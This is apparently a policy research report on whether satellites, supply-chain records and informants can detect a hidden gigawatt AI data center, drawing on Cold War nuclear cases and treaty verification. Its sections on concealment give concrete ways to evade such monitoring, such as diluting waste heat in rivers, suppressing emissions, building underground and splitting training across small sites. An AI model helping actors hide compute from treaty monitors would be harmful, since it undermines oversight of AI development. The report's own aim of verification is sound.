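Analysts have found very large secret projects in remote places. In June 2021, private analysts found a field of missile silos under construction in the deserts of western China. A few weeks later, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found another, with more than 100 suspected silos. According to Good Authority, both groups used commercial satellite images, which required no security clearance, and the pictures of the silos came from Planet Labs.

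The discovery of the silos is the most encouraging precedent for a search on land, but a silo field is easier to recognize than a data center. The silos stood about 3 kilometers apart in a regular grid spread over hundreds of square kilometers, a pattern with few innocent explanations. A data center campus is a compact group of industrial buildings that looks from above like many ordinary projects.

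The builders may not have tried very hard to hide the silos either. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg report speculation that China wanted others to see them, perhaps as part of a "shell game" in which a few missiles move among many silos. They also think the American military probably knew about the fields long before the researchers did, and kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid pressure for a confrontation. If so, published finds understate what a rival state can detect. Published finds also leave out any projects that nobody found.

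A remote site has few neighbors to complain about noise, photograph turbines or fly a thermal drone from the backyard, as a reporter did at Southaven. Without local news, lawsuits or planning meetings, most of the tips that Epoch AI usually starts from would disappear.

But the site would also have little industry to blend into. If a desert region has 200 industrial sites, the same 1% error rate produces two false alarms instead of 1,000, and an analyst could study both in a day. A gigawatt site would need a new road, housing for thousands of construction workers, and either a pipeline or a source of cooling water. In an empty region, any of these would lead an observer to the site.

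On balance, a remote site is probably harder to find for researchers who depend on local tips, but easier for a state that can search systematically with its own satellites and doesn't need those tips. An owner worried mainly about foreign intelligence might prefer an industrial district, where the site would be one of hundreds.

### Searching the sea

Radar is the best tool for searching at sea. Water reflects most of a slanting radar pulse away from the satellite, so a steel hull stands out as a bright spot against dark water. Analysts can compare the images with the positions that many ships broadcast through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transponder system for avoiding collisions. A bright spot with no matching broadcast is either a fixed structure or a vessel that is not reporting its position.

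In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to find industrial vessels and offshore energy structures in the world's coastal waters and tell them apart. The team, led by the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch, combined satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with ships' reported positions. They found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked.

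The result is encouraging for detection because the satellites recorded all those ships without their cooperation, but so many vessels fail to broadcast that their silence isn't suspicious. A gigawatt site should still stand out by its size, since few fishing vessels are even 100 meters long. At 100 kilowatts a rack, the site would need 10,000 racks. With 3 square meters for each rack and its share of the aisles, they would take up 30,000 square meters, about one and a half times the deck area of a supertanker, and any power plant would need additional space.

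A moored site would also stay in one place. The coastal seas contain tens of thousands of fixed structures, mostly wind turbines and oil and gas platforms, but only a few hundred very large floating ones. Governments license nearly all of the floating ones, and oil companies publish the names and positions of many. A new 300-meter hull that stayed in the same spot for months and matched no license or published position would be a strong candidate, even if radar couldn't show what was inside.

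The open ocean is less well covered, because the free radar satellites mostly collect images of land and coasts. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, note that nobody had yet used radar at scale to measure fleets there. They combined radar with AIS in a few areas between September 2019 and January 2020. Vessels that did not broadcast accounted for about 35% of longline fishing north of Madagascar and about 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. Radar therefore works far from shore, but someone has to direct the satellite to take images there. A state with its own radar satellites could do that, while a group that relied on free images could easily miss a site in mid-ocean.

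An observer could find a floating site by tracking the ships that serve it. A gas-powered site without its own gas field would need a large tanker every two and a half weeks. The computers would also need people to maintain them. Teague and colleagues cite a training run at Meta on 16,384 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many common faults require someone to clean or replug a cable by hand. A floating site with dozens of times as many chips would need a resident crew, supported by supply boats or helicopters.

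Cable-laying ships are a weaker clue to an off-grid site, because a site that makes its own electricity needs no power cable. It might not need a data cable either, since most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the outside traffic as modest and intermittent, so a satellite link might be enough. If a site does need a cable, observers can usually follow the ships that lay it through AIS. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cables.

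### Industries that look like a data center

After finding a suspicious site, an analyst has to work out what it does. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation.

Two of these signs are less useful at an off-grid site. The owner can provide backup with a few spare engines in the main power plant, so there may be no separate row of diesel generators. The site also has no incoming high-voltage line, though it will still have transformers between the generators and the computers. The remaining sign is the cooling equipment, which several other industries also need.

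| Site | Where most of the heat leaves | How steady the load is | Best clue to its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center | Coolers beside or on top of the halls, or water | Day and night, with an average of 60–80% of capacity | Fuel arrives but no product leaves |
| Bitcoin mine | Wall fans or dry coolers | Day and night, with cuts when electricity is expensive | Cheap sheds and few backup generators |
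| Aluminum smelter | Roof vents along very long halls | Almost constant | Ore silos, metal stockpiles and a port or railway |
| Gas-liquefaction plant | Turbine exhaust and long rows of air coolers, or seawater | Almost constant | Huge storage tanks, a jetty and a flare |
| Offshore oil or gas platform | Turbine exhaust and seawater | Fairly constant | A flare, wells, pipelines and visiting tankers |

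An aluminum smelter is the easiest to rule out. It uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of metal, so a smelter drawing one gigawatt produces roughly 630,000 tonnes a year. That takes more than a million tonnes of alumina, the refined ore, which arrives by ship or train. About half of the electrical energy is stored in the metal, so a smelter releases much less heat than a data center using the same power. The heat leaves through the roofs of halls that can be a kilometer long.

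A gas-liquefaction plant resembles an off-grid data center much more closely. It also burns gas in rows of turbines, and many of these plants shed their heat through long banks of air coolers. Liquefying a tonne of gas takes about 300 kilowatt-hours, so a gigawatt of compressor power liquefies around 30 million tonnes a year, about as much as the world's largest export terminals do. An analyst with only a thermal or carbon dioxide measurement could easily confuse the two. But a plant of that size would fill more than one large tanker a day and need storage tanks some 80 meters across, so an ordinary image of the shoreline would show which it was.

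Offshore platforms use the same equipment on a smaller scale. Most generate tens of megawatts, so one that released a gigawatt of heat would be unusual. The closest match would be a floating liquefaction plant. The largest, *Prelude* off Australia, is nearly half a kilometer long. Tankers load gas there, but they would unload it at a floating data center. An observer could tell which by comparing how low the ships sit in the water when they arrive and when they leave, which affects both their outline and the draft they report through AIS.

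Bitcoin mines are the hardest to distinguish from AI data centers, because they also turn electricity into heat and ship no product. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW and the largest is up to 500 MW, so few approach a gigawatt, though the Rockdale site that SatVu (2025) photographed may come close. Mining chips tolerate warm air and interruptions, so miners tend to build simple sheds with large fans and no backup power. An AI data center usually has liquid cooling and a sturdier building. These differences come down to cost, and some mining companies have converted sites to AI. New cooling equipment would probably reveal the conversion, but an analyst who had already classified the site as a mine might not check it again.

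Steady heat output is a poor test for telling these sites apart from other industry. Scher and Thiergart propose a narrow daily temperature range as a sign, which would rule out a shopping center or a factory with one shift, but not smelters or liquefaction plants, which also run around the clock. A satellite also wouldn't detect the brief drops in power when a training run fails and restarts, because it passes only once or a few times a day.

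A site's size can often help distinguish it from other industry when steadiness can't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide in 2023, which is probably an undercount. Only a handful reach a gigawatt, and the smelters and liquefaction plants of that size are well known in their industries. A new smelter or liquefaction plant that no metal or gas trader had heard of would be suspicious for that reason alone.

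### Horinger, a test on a rival's site

The most detailed published study of an AI data center in China is Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which covers Huawei's site at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. It reconstructs the site's history from seven high-resolution satellite images, company statements and local reports, and estimates its IT power at 170 MW.

Workers began clearing three zones in October 2023. The western and southern zones later gained enough cooling equipment to suggest AI computing, but the northern one did not. Cooling equipment can help an analyst tell AI halls from ordinary ones on the same campus if the ordinary ones draw much less power.

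The images also gave evidence that particular buildings were running. Many imaging satellites record each color at a slightly different instant, so the blades of a turning fan leave colored smears. Epoch AI saw such smears on some of Building 1's cooling towers in June 2025, and condensed vapor above them in March 2026. In the same March image, Building 4 had no vapor and a crane still stood over it. By May 12 its fans were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as operational. It could have started at any time in the 68 days between the two images. Turning fans are useful evidence alongside thermal images because they show that equipment is on even when it is barely warm, but an operator could also run the fans just to test them.

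Images alone were not enough to estimate the computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend chips, which are less efficient, and assumes from reports about the district that about a quarter of the rack space is empty. Horinger has about 18% of the IT power of Colossus 2, but on these assumptions only 7% of its computing capacity. Even with a correct power measurement, assuming the same computing capacity per megawatt as at Colossus 2 would have given 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

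Epoch AI also uses local sources in its forecasts. It expects Building 2 to start in December 2026 because a local government announced in September that the building had passed a completion check. It takes the chip type and quantity for Building 6 from reports that the building will hold 100,000 of a newer Ascend model.

Horinger is therefore a good test of whether outsiders can monitor a site in a rival country, and a fair test of whether they can identify its use. It does not test whether they can find an unknown site, because officials held a ceremony when construction began. Outsiders also cannot check the capacity estimate against meter readings, so the study shows how much they can infer but not how accurately.

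Ulanqab, about 100 kilometers to the east, may provide a harder test. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek will use a site of roughly one gigawatt there, which could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. The reports come from unnamed people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed its chip order. Ulanqab covers about 55,000 square kilometers, almost 30 times the area of Madison County. Since the fastest gigawatt projects take about a year to build and most take longer, a site on that schedule should show cleared ground now or soon. If researchers who know only that the site is in Ulanqab can find it before anyone publishes an address, that would be much better evidence than Horinger that searching can locate an unknown site.

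### A photograph of a control room

The CIA faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. A gaseous-diffusion plant's output depends heavily on how much electricity it uses, so knowing roughly how much power a plant received would help the CIA estimate its output.

*The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 CIA article by Lowenhaupt that was secret until 1994, describes how a magazine photograph became a starting point for working out how much power reached atomic plants in the Urals. In August 1958, a colleague named Charles Reeves showed Lowenhaupt the photograph, which came from *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet picture magazine. It was of the office in Sverdlovsk from which engineers directed electricity around the region. Reeves had controlled metropolitan Boston's power supply from a very similar room, so he could see more in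 the picture than an ordinary reader or, presumably, the Soviet censor.

Part of this method would still work. Reeves's experience running the same kind of equipment was decisive, and an engineer who had built data centers might similarly recognize one from a detail that an image analyst would overlook. But the method also relied on the plants drawing electricity from a public grid whose operators had their control room photographed. An off-grid site would not appear on a map of that grid. The nearest substitute is supply chain information. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies selling specialized data center components could help reveal hidden sites through their public statements and private records. Orders for dozens of turbines or hundreds of chillers with no known destination would be a useful place to start.

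A site's declared purpose can be true but incomplete. In September 1958, Soviet officials announced at a conference in Geneva that they had opened a nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia". Lowenhaupt recalls in *Somewhere in Siberia* that this announcement became the key to understanding how the Soviet Union produced plutonium for weapons. An observer who treated the site only as a power station would have missed its link to plutonium production.

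CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes how hard it was to interpret even good photographs of Soviet atomic plants taken by the U-2 spy plane. An analyst had hoped the pictures would reveal each plant's size, layout and use of electricity and cooling water. Skilled interpreters needed months of steady work to understand a picture, even with help from the best consultants the agency could find, because Soviet engineers had been unable to copy American plants and had designed their own. Analysts who have learned to recognize data centers from American examples could have the same difficulty with a rival's, especially if its chips need different cooling.

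## How far concealment and smaller sites weaken detection

Owners had announced nearly all the data centers that outsiders have measured from orbit. An owner who wanted secrecy could try to weaken the traces a site leaves, or spread a gigawatt across smaller sites. At a single gigawatt site, concealment would make some kinds of evidence much less reliable, but it would take time and money and probably leave other evidence. Smaller sites are a more serious problem for satellite detection, because below about 10 MW even an undisguised data center looks increasingly like an ordinary building.

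### Heat that leaves without standing out

Releasing waste heat into a large flow of water can make it harder to detect, even at the largest data centers, which Rahman (2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*) and others think are too big to hide. Such a site must release its heat, but a thermal sensor detects a difference in temperature, not a quantity of heat. Zhang and von Hippel calculate that a gigawatt warms 16 cubic meters of water a second by 15 °C, but 1,200 cubic meters a second by only 0.2 °C, the smallest difference that the ASTER sensor could detect.

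Few rivers carry that much water, however, and any discharge is warmer near the outlet than after mixing. In air, cutting the temperature rise from 10 °C to 1 °C would take about 1,000 tonnes of air a second instead of 100, so the owner would need far more fans and coolers. The extra equipment would make the site look larger in an ordinary image, even though it would be fainter in a thermal one. An owner can therefore hide a gigawatt of heat from thermal sensors, but only with a great deal of water, land or equipment.

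Other traces differ in how far an owner can weaken them.

| Trace | How far an owner can weaken it | Main cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Night lights | Almost completely once construction ends | Very little |
| Nitrogen dioxide from turbines | By about 90% | About $50 million a year per gigawatt |
| Carbon dioxide from burning gas | Only by using another energy source | Years of reactor construction, or about 80 square kilometers of panels |
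| Warm surfaces and warm water | Partly | More cooling equipment and fewer possible locations |
| Recognizable buildings and machines | Partly, or almost completely underground | Excavation, delay and harder maintenance |
| Construction work | Very little, though observers may misread its purpose | Slower building |

The owner would have to weaken all of these at once, and reducing one can strengthen another. Soviet planners faced this problem in 1945 when choosing a site for their first plutonium complex. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the project's science director, warned that steam from cooling towers would give the complex away. He proposed a site on Lake Kyzyltash, which could cool the reactors without towers. But Landsat 5 later recorded a plume in the lake 10 °C warmer than the surrounding water. Owners can disguise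 heat, as Bernstein warned, but they have to guess which sensors they will face decades later.

Building underground hides the machinery from cameras, but not the digging or the removal of rock. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. These methods pick up physical effects such as vibration, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sensors must be near the suspected site. The methods can therefore help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a whole country.

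Building underwater moves much of the visible work to shipyards. Teague and colleagues assume 2 MW for each sealed capsule, so a gigawatt would take 500 capsules. That is more power per capsule than anyone has independently verified underwater. They also assume only 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules, few enough to watch by satellite. They consider underwater sites a less likely way to evade a treaty than underground sites or data centers that look like ordinary industrial buildings.

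### Reactors inside a mountain

The closest precedent for hiding gigawatts of heat is Krasnoyarsk-26, a Soviet plutonium complex inside a mountain in Siberia. Bukharin dates its closed city, now called Zheleznogorsk, to 1950. More than 27,000 prisoners were there in 1953. According to Zhang and von Hippel, the complex's three reactors started in September 1958, July 1961 and 1964, and together produced up to 6 GW of heat. That is twice what a reactor-powered gigawatt data center would release.

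The Yenisei River carried away the heat from the three reactors. Zhang and von Hippel give its flow as at least thousands of cubic meters a second, and suggest that perfect mixing might have hidden all three reactors from ASTER. By their own figures, hiding them would take a flow of about 7,200 cubic meters a second. At 3,000, the reactors would have warmed the whole river by about 0.5 °C, which ASTER could detect in principle. At that flow, the 3 GW from a reactor-powered data center would warm the river by 0.24 °C, and a data center that released only 1 GW into it would warm it by 0.08 °C, slightly less than Landsat 8 can distinguish. A large river can therefore dilute a gigawatt of heat almost completely, though the water near the outlet would still be warmer.

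But American intelligence knew about the site before there was any heat to detect. According to the CIA's account of the U-2 flights, American agencies chose atomic sites near Krasnoyarsk as targets on May 27, 1957, 16 months before the first reactor started. The National Security Archive has published a CIA report based on a source who had worked at the construction site. Bukharin writes that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center that made plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he attributes much of that success to overhead images.

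The town was also hard to hide. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), which uses the CIA's name for the site, covers its residential and industrial area. The construction and workers at Krasnoyarsk-26 most likely gave it away, and aerial and satellite images supplied the remaining details.

The case shows that a determined state can put gigawatts of reactors underground, but the first reactor came eight years after the city was founded. The fastest gigawatt data centers take about one year to build. An AI developer that accepted such a delay would fall far behind its rivals, unless a treaty had slowed them too.

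Soviet secrecy was much better at hiding what happened inside buildings. Bukharin doubts that the CIA knew in the 1960s about several weapons institutes and component factories in Moscow, Novosibirsk and other large cities. These places lacked the distinctive features of a reactor or an enrichment plant. A small data center in a city would be more like them than like Krasnoyarsk-26.

### A reactor disguised as a box

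Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, is better evidence that disguise can work. Israel bombed it on September 6, 2007. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)* describes the suspected design as a gas-cooled reactor that could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. North Korea's similar reactor at Yongbyon had a tall exhaust stack and a separate cooling tower, but neither was visible at the Syrian building. Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) explains their absence by citing a report on how Syria had disguised the building.

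Syria planned to cool the reactor with river water. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* reports that images from 2007 show a new pump house near the building. The IAEA judged that the pump house had enough electrical power to cool a reactor producing 25 MW of heat.

At a briefing in April 2008, American intelligence officials said they had noticed the Syrian building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. They identified it after obtaining more evidence in spring 2007, including photographs taken inside. Fox News' *Satellite Images Show Syrian Facility Resembling N. Korean Nuke Reactor* describes a commercial image that independent analysts published after the raid. The image, taken almost a month before the raid, shows a tall, box-like building and what appears to be a pump station. The analysts, who had less evidence than the officials, cautioned that construction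 was not far enough along for a definite comparison with North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

In September 2026, after inspectors returned to Syria, the head of the IAEA said the reactor had been nearly complete, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) lists a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store among the facilities that Syria had also failed to declare. Cadena 3's *Siria intentó desarrollar un reactor nuclear durante el gobierno de Bashar Assad* reports that Syria's new government told the agency about another site in a letter dated July 17, 2026. Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of uranium metal there, almost 19 years after the bombing.

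Al Kibar would have produced 25 MW of heat, a fortieth of the heat from the computers in a gigawatt data center and less than a hundredth of the total from such a site with its own reactors. It never ran, so it provides no evidence of whether Syria could have hidden the warm water. But it shows that a satellite can photograph a building without anyone recognizing it, and that a disguise may last until someone obtains evidence from inside.

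### From 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection weakens as a data center shrinks from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 100. The table converts these sizes to power and compares them with a gigawatt. Its last column assumes air-cooled chillers like those at Colossus 2, with surfaces 10 °C warmer than their surroundings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Sites needed for 1 GW | Cooling equipment | Warming of one Landsat 8 pixel |
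|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 GW | 1 | Hundreds of large units | about 5 °C, in each of four pixels |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10 | Dozens of large units | 2 °C |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 100 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 0.2 °C |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals | 0.02 °C |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 | Ordinary air conditioners on a container | 0.002 °C |

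At 10 MW, the chillers' heat signal is barely above Landsat's noise, and normal variation between roofs and fields would hide it. HotSat-2 could still detect a single warm chiller, but that would not identify the building as a data center. Central chillers serve 19% of American commercial floor space, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. At 0.1 MW, the data center's cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper sensors would detect more of these small sites but would not make them much easier to distinguish from ordinary commercial buildings.

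These limits apply to owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (10 to 100 MW) cannot be ruled out. This conclusion is cautious, since they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal and describe no test in which anyone tried. They say the effect of concealment is very uncertain and needs more research.

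They add that Clymer's classifier, the main basis for the 10 MW limit, can show that sites of that size are detectable but can't show that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than open researchers. The analysis stops at 100 MW, a tenth of the size considered here. A gigawatt plant should be considerably harder to conceal because its owner would have ten times as much heat and machinery to hide, but nobody has measured how much harder.

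### Splitting one training run among many sites

An owner may be able to split a gigawatt across several smaller sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, so companies prefer to keep them close together. In DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then average their changes, and each continues from the average. If they do this every 100 steps, they communicate a hundredth as often.

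Splitting a campus into smaller sites reduces the power at each site but not the total, which may rise because the split arrangement is less efficient. Ten equal sites sharing a gigawatt would draw 100 MW each, and 100 sites would draw 10 MW each. A satellite search that could easily detect the gigawatt campus might fail to recognize any of the smaller sites.

Recent research makes training a model across several smaller sites more plausible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods tolerate sites dropping in and out and work better as models grow. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a decentralized cluster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version developed at Google, which is evidence that a leading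 AI company takes the approach seriously.

However, none of this work shows that developers can split a gigawatt of chips among small sites. Rahman names Covenant-72B as the largest published training run that used DiLoCo, and it took 4.8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 460 H100s could finish that run in a month while drawing about half a megawatt. A gigawatt of chips could do roughly 2,000 times as much in that time.

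Developers could link large sites much more easily. Rahman cites a 2025 analysis that found it technically feasible to train an AI model across 23 data centers linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and drawing 10 GW in total. The average site would draw about 430 MW, over 40 times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to work reliably. A company might choose this design because no single place could supply 10 GW, but spreading out the sites would do little to hide the project.

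*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade. It also repeats an earlier judgment that it is unclear whether low-communication methods can keep up with the most advanced models. It is reasonable to prepare other kinds of monitoring in response, but the published distributed runs are still too small to support an estimate of when this could happen.

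### Falling compute needs

Even without splitting, a given capability may need less power each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities, and better chips to fit more computing into a smaller site. Rahman uses an estimate that the efficiency of algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has improved threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs power *P*₀ today would need

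*P*(*t*) = *P*₀ / 3ᵗ

after *t* years, if it took the same time on the same chips. One gigawatt would fall to 37 MW after three years and 12 MW after four. If the owner also split the work among ten sites, each would need less than 4 MW after three years, which is below the range where satellites are known to be reliable.

The threefold rate is based on past progress and may not last, especially if a treaty restricted research. It also describes only the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A state that wanted to stay ahead of its rivals could use the same improvements to train a better model, and would still want a gigawatt of power. Falling compute needs are therefore a greater problem for a monitor enforcing a permanent limit on capabilities than for a rival looking for the other side's largest project.

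Uranium enrichment went through a similar change with the move from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges, which use roughly a tenth as much energy for the same enrichment. According to Bukharin, the Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and completed a full industrial one in 1964. In a July 1964 estimate, American intelligence analysts still judged that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. American analysts had estimated those plants' electricity use fairly accurately, but that did not reveal a new process that needed much less.

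Centrifuge plants are also harder to detect thermally. Zhang and von Hippel describe Landsat 5 images from July 1992 of a plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, and its sister plant at Gronau, in Germany. Neither plant showed a convincing thermal signature. At its stated capacity, the Almelo plant would have used about 2 to 7 MW, the same as 2,000 to 7,000 H100s. The plant may not have been running, but more likely its roof was too cool for the sensor to distinguish from its surroundings.

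### More sites mean more people who know

The main reply to these arguments is that splitting a project creates more chances for someone to expose it. If each of *n* sites has a chance *p* of exposure in a year, and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one is exposed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 100 sites independently has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one is detected is over 99%. At 0.5% each, it is 39%. Splitting a project into smaller sites makes it less likely to be exposed only if the risk at each site falls faster than the number of sites grows.

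The chance of detecting each site might fall quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces. Finding one of 100 equal sites would also reveal only 1% of the computing capacity, unless it led investigators to the rest. But the sites would probably share suppliers, managers and engineers, so one informant or set of purchase records could expose many of them.

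*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the "extensive human networks" behind data centers, which include researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. Rahman adds that a smaller operation is less visible and less expensive but takes longer, which gives whistleblowers and investigators more time. Baker and colleagues are less certain how well whistleblower programs would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a project needs and how loyal they are.

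The Soviet record has evidence both that concealment can work and that it can fail. The security services avoided sending prisoners with less than three years left to serve to nuclear construction sites, and made soldiers who had worked there sign 25-year secrecy agreements. The CIA still found someone who had worked at Krasnoyarsk-26. Information about the centrifuge program also leaked when Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on it, went home and patented the design in the West. Soviet managers chose not to object, to avoid revealing that they were using the design, and years later American analysts still thought large-scale production unlikely.

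## What rival states and treaty monitors can do with a detection

A government with spy satellites, a researcher with a commercial image and an international inspector might all detect the same hidden data center, but they would differ in whom they could persuade and whether anyone would let them inside. No treaty yet gives anyone the right to inspect AI data centers, so an inspection would need the consent of the state that controls the site. A detection can still lead to diplomatic pressure or more spying without that consent.

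### Three observers

| Observer | What it can see | Whom it can convince | What it may have to keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own spy satellites | The sharpest images, taken where and when it chooses, plus intercepted messages and informants' reports | Its own leaders and close allies | How sharp its images are and who its informants are |
| State or researcher buying commercial images | Visible detail of about 30 cm and thermal detail of about 3.5 m, if the company will sell them | Anyone willing to look at the pictures | Little, except which places it is interested in |
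| International body | Commercial images, tips from member states and the inside of any site it may enter | Most of its members, including some that distrust the accuser | The inspected state's secrets and the sources of its tips |

The states with the best satellites are often the least able to publish their images, because a published image shows rivals how sharp the camera is and so what to hide. According to The National, observers think the United States has powerful thermal satellites but shares their images only with Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Other countries would have to trust the American description of what the images show. Baker and colleagues say one drawback of using national intelligence to verify AI agreements is that third parties have difficulty checking it.

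Showing other governments the images does not always settle what a site is. In February 2003, the United States showed the UN Security Council satellite pictures of what it described as Iraqi chemical-weapons bunkers with decontamination trucks beside them. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of such weapons. The United States had misinterpreted genuine pictures, so a government shown a picture of a supposed AI data center would have good reason to question the interpretation.

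Commercial images are easier to use in public than classified ones. Vantor, an American satellite company formerly called Maxar, points out in *When Events Can Be Seen from Space* (2026) that governments can share its pictures widely because they are unclassified. At Natanz, for example, its images show Iran clearing debris and repairing an enrichment plant that the strikes of June 2025 had heavily damaged. Vantor is promoting its own product, but governments can find a site with a classified satellite, then buy a commercial image of it to show to others. This doesn't reveal how good the classified image was, though a rival may still wonder how the buyer knew where to look. The National describes SatVu's thermal images as a way to share intelligence with allies in the Middle East without releasing sensitive information.

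An international body usually has no satellites of its own, but states are less likely to dismiss its findings as one rival's accusation against another. In return for access, it has to protect what its inspectors learn. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a rule requiring the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and notes that staff who leak them face criminal penalties.

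### When companies withhold images

During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, then extended the delay to 14 days in March, The American Bazaar (2026) reports. The company said the longer delay was meant to keep adversaries from using the images to attack the United States and its allies, according to Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026).

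On April 4, Planet told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region indefinitely. The restriction covered images taken since March 9, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended. Shakil (2026) reports that the American government had asked all satellite imaging companies to do the same. The request was for companies to act "voluntarily", according to Planet's email, quoted in The Free Press Journal. Vantor applied its own long-standing access controls, according to New Space Economy's *Satellite Imagery Blackout* (2026). Less than a month earlier, Vantor had argued in its post about Natanz that satellite images make facts harder to hide.

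The American government still had its own satellites, so the restriction mainly affected everyone else. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* describes commercial images as one of the few tools news organizations have for verifying strikes. A dispute over a secret data center could easily arise during a similar crisis, when governments have the most reason to restrict images and outsiders most need them to check government claims.

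Some images from the period covered by Planet's restriction remained available. TheWrap's article includes a picture of a burning oil depot in Oman, made from Europe's free Sentinel data on March 13, four days into that period. Sentinel-2's 10-meter pixels would be enough to show a new campus or a very large hull, but not to count its turbines.

Buyers of sharp thermal images have even fewer alternatives, since they depend largely on one satellite, SatVu's HotSat-2. If it failed, as HotSat-1 did, or if the British government restricted its images, most buyers would be left with Landsat and other coarse public sensors until a competitor launched a sharper one. The National reports that UP42, a platform owned by Saudi Arabia's Neo Space Group, now resells SatVu's images. Buyers who use UP42 still depend on the same satellite.

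### How treaties protected satellites

Some arms treaties have needed no special arrangements for verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of naval agreements in the early 20th century, when governments thought nobody could hide the construction of a fleet. If a gigawatt data center were equally hard to hide, a treaty banning such sites could also work without special arrangements.

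Nuclear missiles were harder to count than battleships, and the Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), these problems held up agreement until the early 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union settled for national technical means, such as satellites, aerial photography, seismographs and other intelligence gathering. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Later treaties repeated the promise and, from 1987, added inspections.

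Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, each side could monitor the other with satellites and other "national technical means" as long as it respected international law. The treaty barred both sides from interfering with this monitoring, for example by blinding a satellite with a laser. It also banned concealment that impeded verification from a distance, but allowed ordinary cover at missile bases and shelters against the weather.

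A treaty can also require a state to make itself easier to observe. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, either side could ask the other up to six times a year to open the roofs of missile shelters at certain bases. The other side then had six hours to bring the missiles into the open for satellites to photograph. An AI treaty could similarly require the operator of a declared data center to switch its coolers off for one pass of a thermal satellite and run them at full load for the next, so that analysts could see how the site looks in each condition.

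The rule against concealment would be much harder to write for data centers, because many measures that hide a data center also have ordinary purposes, while a tarpaulin over a missile launcher has few innocent uses. Catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides help meet clean-air rules, insulation saves energy, and a roof keeps rain off the turbines. An owner could defend almost any of these measures as normal engineering unless negotiators listed the specific practices they meant to ban, such as covering outdoor coolers or releasing warm water far below the surface.

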